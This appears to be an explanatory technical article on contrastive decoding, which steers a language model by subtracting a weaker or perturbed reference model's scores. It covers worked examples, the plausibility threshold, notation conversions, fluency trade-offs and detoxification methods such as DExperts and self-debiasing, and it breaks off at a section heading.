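# Contrastive decoding: the limits of steering language models by subtracting a weaker or perturbed reference model

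## What does it mean to subtract one language model from another?

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes without retraining it. A deliberately worse model, called the reference model, runs beside the base model. At every step, the decoding program subtracts part of the reference model's scores from the base model's scores before picking the next word. Papers also call the two models the expert and the amateur, or call the reference model an anti-expert or a contrastive branch. Li, Holtzman and colleagues named the method in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). They reasoned that small language models fail in the same ways as large ones, by repeating themselves or drifting off topic, but do so more often, so the difference between the two helps show which words to prefer. Researchers have since tried the same subtraction to reduce toxic text, harmful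 answers and hallucination (output that is false or unsupported by the given text, image or sound).

### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

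Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Many papers write their formulas with log-probabilities instead of logits for the same reason, as the two differ by the same amount for every token within one model at one step.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), explains that greedy decoding tends to give repetitive and predictable text, and that sampling gives more variety. But sampling can occasionally draw an odd token, and later tokens build on it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides all logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a value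 above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it has no effect on greedy decoding.

### The formula

Most recent papers use this rule:

new logit = (1 + α) × base logit − α × reference logit

The contrast weight α sets how strongly the subtraction counts, and α = 0 gives back the base model. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is:

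new probability ∝ p_base^(1+α) / p_ref^α

where "∝" means that one still has to divide by the sum over all tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, arrive at the formula from the probability side. They start with the base probability of a token and multiply it by (p_base / p_ref)^α, a factor above 1 if the base model finds the token likelier than the reference does and below 1 if it finds it less likely. If the two models agree on every token, nothing changes, whatever the weight.

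Suppose the base model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the reference gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. At α = 1, the unnormalised scores are 0.60² / 0.70 = 0.51 for A, 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.90 for B and 0.10² / 0.20 = 0.05 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.61 and 0.03. B is now the most likely token, although both models rank A first.

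| Token | Base | Reference | Logit gap Δ | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 1 with token D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 11.51 | – | 0.87 |

(The last row and column come into play below. The logit gaps here are differences of log-probabilities, which is harmless for the reason given above.)

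### Only differences between gaps matter

The logit gap Δ of a token is its base logit minus its reference logit, so the rule above is the same as base logit + α × Δ. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, a benchmark for contrastive decoding on images, spell out what follows for any two tokens that compete for the same position. The margin between them, meaning the difference of their logits, changes by

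α × (Δ_A − Δ_B)

In the example, A starts with a margin of 0.69 over B. The gaps differ by −1.25, so at α = 1 the margin becomes −0.56 and B wins. Greedy decoding still picks A until α reaches about 0.55, so below that weight the subtraction has no visible effect at this step.

The reference model assigns A a higher probability than the base model does, so A's gap is negative. The subtraction still raises A's probability relative to C's, from six times as high to about ten times, because C's gap is even more negative.

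So a reference model can be bad in general and still be useless for correcting a particular error. If damaging the model lowers the scores of the right word and the wrong word by the same amount, the subtraction doesn't change the gap between them. If the damage raises the right word's score relative to the wrong one's, the subtraction favours the wrong word. A larger α can't fix either problem, because for a given text so far, the two models determine the sign of the difference and α only multiplies it.

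### The plausibility threshold

We now add a nonsense token D, which has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model and 10⁻⁹ under the reference. (The other base probabilities shrink slightly to make room, which makes no difference to the figures.) At α = 1, D's unnormalised score is 0.0001² / 10⁻⁹ = 10, more than ten times that of B, and after normalising it takes 87% of the probability. D scores higher than B at any weight above about 0.77, but it affects sampling at lower weights too. At α = 0.5, its probability is already 2.7%, up from 0.01% under the base model.

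The formula can give a token a high score either because the base model has learned something the reference hasn't, or because both models give the token almost no probability and the reference gives it even less. Li and colleagues found an example of the second case in the token "NetMessage", to which their base model gave a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and their reference 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Its ratio was higher than that of every sensible continuation.

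They also describe the reverse failure, in which a correct token loses because both models find it likely. The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the log of their ratio is only 0.0006, and a bad continuation with a higher ratio wins. Small models get a great deal of grammar and common sense right, so penalizing everything they find likely penalizes that too.

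The remedy for both problems is the plausibility threshold β. The program keeps only tokens whose base probability is at least β times that of the base model's top token, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. With β = 0.1, the value used throughout the paper, the cut-off in the example is 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, which removes D but keeps C. The resulting probabilities are again 0.35, 0.61 and 0.03. At this β, the rule keeps tokens whose base logits are within 2.3 of the top token's.

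Because the cut-off is proportional to the top probability, the filter is strict when the base model is confident and loose when it isn't. When "orn" has probability 0.99, no other token can reach the cut-off of 0.099, so "orn" is the only candidate left and the reference can't affect the choice. In general, the subtraction can't change anything once the top token has more than 1/(1+β) of the probability, which is about 91% for β = 0.1. Contrastive decoding with a threshold therefore acts only at steps where the base model is uncertain, and there it only chooses among tokens that the base model already rated as plausible.

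### Other ways of writing the same thing

Published contrast weights must be converted before they can be compared, and the notation doesn't make this easier. Li and colleagues use α for the threshold. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) also uses α for the threshold, and β for the contrast weight.

The original 2022 method scores a token by log p_base − log p_ref, a pure log-ratio. O'Brien and Lewis point out that this is where the common formula ends up as α grows without limit: the extra copy of the base model becomes negligible, and only the ratio decides. In the example, the ratios are 0.86 for A, 3 for B and 0.5 for C. B wins here as well, but A's sixfold lead over C has shrunk to less than twofold, because the score no longer takes any account of how likely the base model found each token. That extra copy is a real safeguard.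 At α = 1 "NetMessage" would have scored about 0.0001 before normalising, far behind any plausible word. (D shows that the safeguard is not enough by itself.)

A third form subtracts only a fraction of the reference: base logit − (1/T) × reference logit. It arises when one applies a temperature T to the reference before subtracting. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, work with this version and take out a factor of 1 − 1/T. Doing the same here gives

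base − (1/T) × reference = (1 − 1/T) × [(1 + α) × base − α × reference], with α = 1/(T − 1)

The factor in front acts as an overall temperature of T/(T − 1), which equals 1 + α. It has no effect on greedy decoding, but it does change the probabilities used in sampling. For example, T = 2 corresponds to α = 1 sampled at temperature 2, which gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.12. This distribution is flatter than the 0.35, 0.61 and 0.03 they get at temperature 1.

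The conversion matters when comparing α values across papers. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for making chat models safer, uses base − α × reference, so its α is 1/T. An α of 0.5 in that notation corresponds to α = 1 in the common formula, and 0.9 would correspond to α = 9.

O'Brien and Lewis show that all these weights and temperatures reduce to two coefficients, one on the base logits and one on the reference logits. They say their formula reaches every combination except equal coefficients, but with positive weights and temperatures it also can't reach a reference coefficient larger than the base coefficient. Li and colleagues used both of these excluded settings in the main experiments of their 2022 paper. They set the reference temperature to 1.0 for OPT models, which makes the coefficients equal, and to 0.5 for GPT-2 models, which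 makes the reference coefficient twice the base coefficient. The OPT setting corresponds to an infinite α, and the GPT-2 setting is beyond even that. In both cases, the plausibility threshold limits which tokens the subtraction can promote.

### Where the reference comes from

The reference logits can come from any source, as long as both sets of logits cover the same vocabulary, because the formula subtracts them token by token.

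The reference can be a separate model. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the base model's family. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, typically fine-tunes a model on non-factual data so that it produces the falsehoods that subtracting it should help suppress. O'Brien and Lewis also tried a model saved early in its training.

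The other option is to run the base model a second time with a handicap. Shi and colleagues withhold a document. In their example, the document lists three World Cup wins for Argentina (1978, 1986 and 2022), but LLaMA, which learned from older data, still answers "Two". That answer is presumably even more likely without the document, so subtracting the run without it moves the model's answer toward what the document says. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add random noise to a picture. When asked about a black banana, the model shifts toward "yellow" and "green" as the noise increases, because text usually describes bananas that way. Subtracting the noisy run is meant to counter this habit. Zhong and colleagues replace the system prompt, the standing instruction in front of a user's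 question, with one that asks for harmful behaviour.

Some methods work inside the network. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reads a provisional prediction from an early layer and subtracts it from the final one. In its example, which asks for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" stays about equally likely through the layers while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more likely, so Olympia has the larger gap. At each token, DoLa uses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. Other methods change the model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on previous tokens. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) switches off the heads that copy information from earlier in the text. A related method, *HICD* (2025), scatters the model's attention and uses the same formula.

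| Reference | Example | What sets it apart from the base model | Extra computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Li and colleagues: OPT-125M beside OPT-13B | Size, and whatever comes with size | Small |
| Model fine-tuned on bad text | Liu and colleagues: toxic comments | The bad trait, plus the style of the training text | One run of the fine-tuned model |
| Earlier checkpoint | O'Brien and Lewis: a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 10% or 23% of the way through training | Late learning (here also size) | One run of the checkpoint |
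| Early layer | Chuang and colleagues | Whatever the later layers add | Very small |
| Misleading prompt | Zhong and colleagues | The instruction | A second run of the base model |
| Missing context | Shi and colleagues | The supplied document | A second run of the base model |
| Damaged image | Leng and colleagues | Visual detail | A second run of the base model |
| Damaged forward pass | Gema and colleagues | Access to earlier text | A second run of the base model |

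O'Brien and Lewis estimate that adding a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reference model to a 65-billion-parameter base model increases computation by 3.25%, including the effect of slightly longer outputs. Running the base model twice, with the second run as the reference, roughly doubles the computation.

The third column of the table is the main concern, because subtraction amplifies every difference between the two models, wanted or not. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of such methods, notes that a weakened reference model may have lost ordinary language skill as well as, or instead of, gaining the unwanted bias. Huang also points out that relying more on a document does not always make the output more accurate. If the document contains a wrong date, removing the document may make that date less likely, and the subtraction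 then promotes the error. The same caution applies to contrasting layers, because a prediction that grows stronger with depth can still be wrong.

### From mutual information to contrastive decoding

The subtraction predates today's chat models. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, worked on dialogue systems that answered almost anything with "I don't know". They scored each reply by log p(reply given the message) − λ × log p(reply), where the second term comes from a model that is not given the message. With λ = 1 this is the mutual information between message and reply, so the method is called mutual-information decoding. The second model is a missing-context reference, and λ plays the role of 1/T. The main drawback is that the subtracted term penalises fluent replies as well as dull ones, and the system sometimes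 produced ungrammatical replies as a result. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words.

DExperts (2021) used a model trained on toxic online comments instead of removing context. Its full version combines three models as base + α × (expert − anti-expert), where the anti-expert is the toxic model and the expert is fine-tuned on non-toxic comments from the same source. The toxic model differs from the base model, GPT-2, both in being toxic and in sounding like online comments, and subtracting it from the expert cancels most of the second difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, they obtained the common formula. They also restricted the candidates to the base model's most likely tokens before combining the scores, an early form of the plausibility threshold.

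The 2022 paper then dropped the training, because an ordinary small model could serve as an anti-expert for general writing. It treats mutual-information decoding as a special case of its method, in which both models are the same and the reference sees less of the text. Image-generation researchers had separately arrived at the same arithmetic with classifier-free guidance, a technique for making a generated picture follow its description more closely. Shi and colleagues and Leng and colleagues both note that this technique takes (1 + α) times the prediction made with the description and subtracts α times the prediction made without it.

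## When does subtraction damage fluency and coherence?

The reference's predictions are mostly right, so subtracting them penalizes correct words along with bad ones. This happens whether the reference is a small model or the base model run without a document or with a damaged image. For example, *CWCD* (2026) presents a method for writing chest X-ray reports in which the reference run gets a masked X-ray. That run can still predict the words that grammar requires, so subtracting it at every step lowers the scores of those words too, even though they don't depend on the image.

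Li and colleagues call the two resulting errors false positives (nonsense that scores well, like "NetMessage") and false negatives (correct tokens that score badly, like the "orn" in "unicorn"). The log-ratio for "NetMessage" is 10.6, while human-written Wikipedia text averages 0.62 per token, so one nonsense token can outscore about seventeen average tokens combined. Chang and colleagues later called false negatives "obvious blindness".

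The formula affects how easily the second error happens. Under the pure log-ratio of the 2022 method, any token with a ratio above 1.0006 scores higher than "orn", unless a filter removes it first. In the common formula at α = 1, a token with a base probability of 0.001 scores higher only if that probability is about a thousand times what the reference model assigns it. The extra copy of the base model therefore makes the error much rarer, but doesn't rule it out.

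### What the 2022 tests measured

Li and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and two OPT models (6.7 and 13 billion), subtracting the smallest model in the same family from each. They gave the models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and had them continue each text for 256 tokens. They used beam search, which here kept five partial texts at each step and returned the one with the best total score.

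They scored the results in four ways:

- **Diversity** is the share of distinct word sequences among all sequences of two words, multiplied by the same share for three and for four words. Text that loops scores near 0, and text that never repeats a sequence scores 1.
- **MAUVE** compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more alike.
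- **Coherence** is the similarity between the prompt and the continuation, after a separate model has turned each into a vector. It mostly measures whether the text stays on topic.
- **Perplexity** is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token under some scoring model. A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model found the text about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

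The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia prompts. Nucleus sampling, the standard method at the time, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a fixed share, here 95%.

| Decoding method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 34 |
| Contrastive decoding, beam search | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 18 |
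| Contrastive decoding, sampling | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 18 |
| Contrastive decoding without the threshold | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 200,000 |

(The first two perplexities come from the paper's full results, which list 25 instead of 18 for contrastive decoding with beam search, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.)

With the threshold in place, contrastive decoding had the best MAUVE and coherence scores in all three domains, for both GPT-2 XL and the largest OPT model. Its output was far more diverse than greedy decoding's and usually a little less diverse than nucleus sampling's. The largest gap with nucleus sampling was in GPT-2 XL's stories, where contrastive decoding scored 0.83 for diversity and nucleus sampling scored 0.94.

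Human raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of continuations. Averaged over the settings, they preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, but only 1.4 times as often for fluency. Contrastive decoding's wins significantly outnumbered its ties and losses combined in only one of the six fluency comparisons with nucleus sampling. For stories by GPT-2 XL, raters preferred nucleus sampling for fluency (49% to 40%). Contrastive decoding therefore mainly helped the text stay on topic, and its fluency was about the same or somewhat better.

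Some of that improvement came from shortening the reference's prompt rather than from the difference in model size. In the main experiments, the reference received only the last token of the prompt, so the subtraction also favoured words that depended on the rest of it. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-2's reference the full prompt, coherence on Wikipedia fell from 0.69 to 0.60, slightly above nucleus sampling's 0.57. On news and stories, well over half of the lead over nucleus sampling also disappeared. But human raters preferred the shortened-prompt version for coherence by only 42% to 40%, so the automatic score probably exaggerates the effect.

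The gains also did not carry over to summarization. Subtracting a small summarization model produced summaries that overlapped less with human-written ones than those from ordinary beam search. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small model's top choices already being good. One would expect subtraction to work worst in this situation, because the reference makes few mistakes worth penalizing.

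### The fluency measures have blind spots

A single score can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. Without the threshold, GPT-2 XL produced gibberish, which got a perfect diversity score because it never repeated itself. Perplexity wrongly favors repetitive text. Under the base model, repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token (a perplexity of about 2), while human-written text had −3.20 (about 25). The log-ratio ranks them correctly, at 0.21 per token for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text. This is the best direct evidence that the subtraction penalizes repetition as intended. However, the log-ratio hardly separates human text from sampled text, which averaged 0.59.

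Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, also found perplexity an unreliable guide to fluency in newer models, since it is low for trivial repetition and can be high for good but complex prose. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and edits to a model's internal activations, and had a large language model grade the results after checking its grades against human ones. The ratio of distinct words to total words tracked fluency more closely than perplexity did. They didn't test contrastive decoding, but the problem lies in the measure, so it applies there too.

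Within weeks of the original paper, Su and Xu (2022) challenged the use of MAUVE in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*. They compared the GPT-2 XL texts that Li and colleagues had released with texts from contrastive search. Contrastive search, which uses no reference model despite its name, penalizes a candidate token when the model's internal representation of it resembles that of an earlier token. Four native speakers judged which text was more likely to be human-written, and chose contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the domain. Contrastive decoding nevertheless had higher MAUVE scores, such as 0.92 against 0.84 on news.

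One of the paper's examples shows a kind of repetition that counting word sequences can miss. In a news story about drone strikes, contrastive decoding wrote sentence after sentence beginning "The drones would", each with a slightly different ending. The news texts as a group still had a diversity score of about 0.92.

There are two reasons for caution about this comparison. Su had helped develop contrastive search, and the study's own coherence score is the average log-probability under another language model, on which the endless loops of greedy decoding score highest. The human preference is harder to dismiss because it was consistent across all three domains. It shows that texts with excellent automatic scores could still read as repetitive, which is compatible with the earlier finding that contrastive decoding beats nucleus sampling.

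### What the threshold prevents, and what it costs

Removing the plausibility threshold reduced MAUVE from 0.92 to 0.01. The main GPT-2 setting subtracts twice the reference log-probabilities, so a moderate α would presumably do less damage. Still, the result shows that the original method needs the threshold to keep the text readable.

Li and colleagues also tried sampling from the contrastive scores instead of searching for the sequence with the highest total score. Surprisingly, sampling produced more repetitive text in most settings (a diversity of 0.81 against 0.89 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia). This is probably because search consistently picks tokens that are improbable under the reference model, whereas sampling sometimes draws a token that is also probable under it, and small models tend to assign high probability to repetition. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, sampling gave more diverse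 text than search (0.90 against 0.83). Raters preferred search for both coherence (53.5% to 42.4% for GPT-2 XL) and fluency (43.4% to 23.2%), and by smaller margins for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model.

A strict threshold protects the text by stopping the subtraction from affecting the choice of token. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the cut-off to 0.12, which removes C. At β = 0.6 the cut-off is 0.36 and only A remains, so the subtraction cannot promote B however large α is.

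Between these extremes, the threshold makes sampling less random. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, isolates this effect by applying the threshold without any subtraction. As β rises, the sampled answers become closer to greedy ones. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) likewise describes the threshold as turning sampling into mostly greedy search. That can help when a question has one right answer, but it reduces variety in a story or a large collection of texts.

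*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tests the threshold and the subtraction separately, which is rare, although it judges text by its value as training material. The main model had about 100 million parameters, and the reference was an early checkpoint of it. One collection of text came from plain sampling, one from sampling with the threshold (β = 0.1) but no subtraction, and one from sampling from the pure log-ratio with the same threshold. New models were then trained on the original text mixed with one of these collections.

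| Added training text | Grammar test (BLiMP) | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.03 | 27.82 |
| Plain sampling | 72.09 | 28.14 |
| Threshold only | 71.67 | 25.47 |
| Threshold and subtraction | 71.72 | 30.38 |

BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Models trained on contrastive text scored slightly lower than those trained on plain samples, but no lower than those trained on text made with the threshold alone. This suggests that the threshold caused the small loss by cutting off rare tokens, and that the subtraction did no further harm. On entity tracking, which requires following how things change through a text, the threshold alone lowered scores, but adding the subtraction raised them above those from plain samples. The grammar differences are under half a point, with standard errors of around 0.2, and the experiment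 did not directly measure how varied the texts were. It is unclear whether these results hold for models thousands of times larger.

### A bad token stays in the text

A language model predicts each token from all the preceding text, including its own mistakes, so an altered token affects every later step. Suppose the subtraction creates a 1% chance of a nonsense token at each step. If the steps are independent, about 92% of 256-token texts will contain at least one. Both models must then continue from text that neither would normally have produced. If the base model's predictions become less certain as a result, its top probability falls and the cut-off falls with it, so more odd tokens pass the filter.

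Damaged text can still read fluently. Huang points out that once a wrong name is in the text, reweighting the following tokens may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Correcting the error requires going back to change the name, which greedy decoding and ordinary sampling never do. Beam search offers limited protection because it can drop a partial text in favor of one that scores better. But it ranks partial texts by the same contrastive score, so it won't discard an error that raises the score.

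### Measurements on newer models

Recent papers on contrastive decoding mostly report accuracy or hallucination rates, and few measure how well the text reads. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) reports the most detailed figures. It subtracts Qwen2.5-1.5B from Qwen2.5-7B, using the formula base − λ × reference, to make creative writing less predictable. Subtraction alone raised perplexity from 4.5 to about 54,000, a collapse much like the one in the 2022 ablation.

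Part of that figure may be an artefact of how their program matches tokens between the two vocabularies. It assigns a reference logit of 0 to any token without a match. Since the zero point of logits is arbitrary, this can give unmatched tokens a large and meaningless advantage.

They then added a probability floor, a penalty for repeated tokens and a ban on repeated sequences. With these controls and a penalty on clichéd phrases, perplexity was 12.5 at λ = 0.6, 42.8 at λ = 1.2 and 92.2 at λ = 2.4. Setting λ to 0.6 weights the base model and the subtracted reference in the same proportions as α = 1.5. The other two settings give the reference more weight than the base model, which no positive α can do. Similarity to the prompt changed less, falling from 0.56 without subtraction to 0.46 at the strongest setting.

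The type of floor may explain some of the remaining rise. The floor removes tokens whose base probability is below a fixed value (0.003 for creative writing), however confident the model is. After "unic", a wrong token with a base probability of 0.003 and a reference probability of 0.001 would pass, and at λ = 1.2 it would be about twelve times as likely as "orn". A plausibility threshold of β = 0.1 would remove it.

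Sixteen people who regularly use AI for creative tasks nevertheless rated the text at λ = 1.2 as more coherent than ordinary samples (3.92 vs. 3.48 out of 5). The perplexity here is measured with the base model, so it rises whenever the text departs from what that model would have written, even if it reads well. The sample is small, and each person saw only one text per system and task. They also rated the full system with all its controls, so the ratings don't show that strong subtraction is harmless by itself.

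Some evidence suggests that subtraction has little effect on response length. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) takes 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models after preference training and subtracts the same models from before it, with a plausibility threshold. The distribution of response lengths stayed stable across the range from ordinary decoding to the pure log-ratio, while response quality changed considerably.

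Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, found that subtraction changed the length of responses, apparently in a useful way. They tested Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their method subtracts only at steps where the model is less confident than it was at most of its recent steps. The reference is the same model with the earlier tokens it was most confident about replaced by placeholders. With Qwen3-8B, responses became substantially shorter on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and stayed about the same length on problems from two other competitions, HMMT and BRUMO.

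Tang and colleagues argue that subtracting at every step wastes effort on tokens that were never in doubt. The plausibility threshold already prevents changes at the most certain of those steps, but their rule also skips subtraction at many steps where several candidates would pass the threshold. Their main comparison is with ordinary decoding and another selective method, so it doesn't show how much subtracting at every step would have damaged the same models' output.

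## Does subtracting a toxic model make text less toxic, and at what cost?

Subtracting a toxic model makes language models write less toxic text, according to both automatic scorers and human raters. If nothing is added back, the text also becomes less fluent and less varied, and the subtraction probably suppresses harmless text by and about minorities. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 and concerns models that simply continue a text, not how chat models respond to harmful requests.

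### DExperts

Liu and colleagues built DExperts from three versions of GPT-2. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned an anti-expert on toxic online comments and an expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. At each step, DExperts keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. It then adds α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit) to each remaining token's base logit, with α = 2, and samples the next token.

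Subtracting a toxic model can catch words that a list of banned words would miss. In one example, the text so far is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Both "her" and "his" are harmless by themselves, but the toxic model gives "her" more weight, so the subtraction steers the text away from a description of violence.

The main test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. Each system wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer, then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The table gives the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity is measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, and diversity is the share of three-token sequences that are distinct.

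| System | Average highest score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.53 | 52% | 25 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.49 | 46% | 41 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on clean web pages | 0.43 | 36% | 31 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 22% | 60 | 0.83 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 13% | 32 | 0.84 |
| DExperts without the expert | 0.35 | 19% | 52 | 0.73 |

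(GeDi reweights tokens with a smaller model that has learned to tell toxic from non-toxic text.)

The non-toxic expert did little by itself, so most of the effect comes from the difference between the two fine-tuned models. An expert and anti-expert of only 124 million parameters each reduced toxicity slightly further, to 12% of prompts, but raised perplexity to 38. When Liu and colleagues trained both models on only about 650 comments each, DExperts still reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level.

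The worst of 25 continuations is a poor guide to a typical one. If all prompts were equally risky, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would correspond to a 2.9% chance per continuation, and 13% to 0.55%. These low rates may be why human raters saw a smaller difference. Raters who compared single continuations judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. They found the two equally fluent, despite DExperts' higher perplexity.

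Gains were less consistent in later tests. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of openly or implicitly toxic statements about social groups, and used a different automatic scorer, Detoxify. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 54% to 48% for GPT-2 XL. For Falcon-7B it fell from 59% to 29%, but perplexity rose from 11 to 28. Across the four models tested, a larger drop in toxicity always came with a larger relative rise in perplexity. *UniDetox* (2025), which presents a competing method, also reports that DExperts' results vary considerably between models.

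### Subtracting only the toxic model

The last row of the table is the best test of pure subtraction. Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, which gives the common formula with α = 2 (three times the base logit minus twice the toxic logit). This reduced toxicity more than any method in the table except full DExperts, but perplexity doubled and diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

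Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast. Without the expert, nothing cancels the toxic model's online-comment style, so subtracting that model boosts tokens that are unusual in any online comment, whatever the prompt. This may explain why the text became both stranger and more uniform. Liu and colleagues used the same α as for the full version, so a smaller α might have done less damage.

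Their sentiment experiments show another limit of pure subtraction. They wanted positive continuations of prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. With a positive expert and a negative anti-expert, 36% of continuations were positive. Subtracting the negative model alone achieved only 4%, though at a lower weight (2.0 instead of 3.2). Steering away from negative text evidently doesn't reliably produce positive text. Avoiding toxicity is an easier goal, since any harmless continuation will do.

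Liu and colleagues also varied α between 1.0 and 2.2 for full DExperts. Toxicity traded off smoothly against perplexity, and fluency did not suddenly collapse at any weight. They chose α = 2 based on this trade-off. For sentiment, they stopped at 3.2 because the curve was flattening, and further losses of fluency brought smaller gains in control. They published no such curve for pure subtraction.

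### Self-debiasing penalizes only what a toxic prompt favours

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) describes a method that needs no toxic training text. It uses the base model as the reference, with a line such as "The following text contains a threat" placed before the text. For toxicity, the line mentions "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language".

For each token, the method computes d, the token's ordinary probability minus its probability in the second run. If d is zero or positive, the token keeps its ordinary probability. If d is negative, the method multiplies that probability by e^(λd), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

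The following table applies this rule to the four tokens from the first section's example, with λ = 10.

| Token | Base | Reference | Plain subtraction, α = 1, no threshold | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 0.87 | 0.0002 |

Unlike plain subtraction, self-debiasing never raises a token's score for being unlikely under the reference. D therefore gains only a little from the rescaling, and the method doesn't need a plausibility threshold to exclude nonsense. Self-debiasing also preserves the relative odds of any two tokens that the toxic prompt doesn't favour, whereas plain subtraction changes the relative odds of any two tokens with different logit gaps.

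Self-debiasing is weak against rare toxic words. Suppose the toxic prompt raises a slur's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. Plain subtraction at α = 1 divides the slur's score by 100. Self-debiasing uses the difference between the two probabilities, about 0.01, so at λ = 10 it lowers the score by only 9%. This matters little for beam search, which Schick and colleagues used, but would matter more for sampling.

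They argue that simply asking the model for harmless text would work poorly because models of the time handled negation badly. They also argue that the prompt "The following text is not racist" makes text connected with racism more likely, since people have little reason to say this about text on an unrelated topic.

"Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing" tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text. Perspective API classified 61% of the ordinary continuations as toxic, compared with 46% at λ = 10 and 30% at λ = 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at λ = 10 and to 21.4 at λ = 100. These figures are the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, so they can't be compared with those for DExperts. Banning 403 words reduced toxic continuations to 45%, about the same as λ = 10, and combining the two reduced them to 37%.

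Human raters saw a similar improvement at λ = 100. They judged 39% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 20% of the steered ones, and found the steered text slightly more fluent (87% against 83%). Schick and colleagues nevertheless report that the method often penalizes harmless words. It also fails where the prompt leaves few plausible continuations. After a quoted insult and the words "and I", GPT-2 XL produced the same death threat with self-debiasing at λ = 10 as without it.

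### Harmless text by and about minorities

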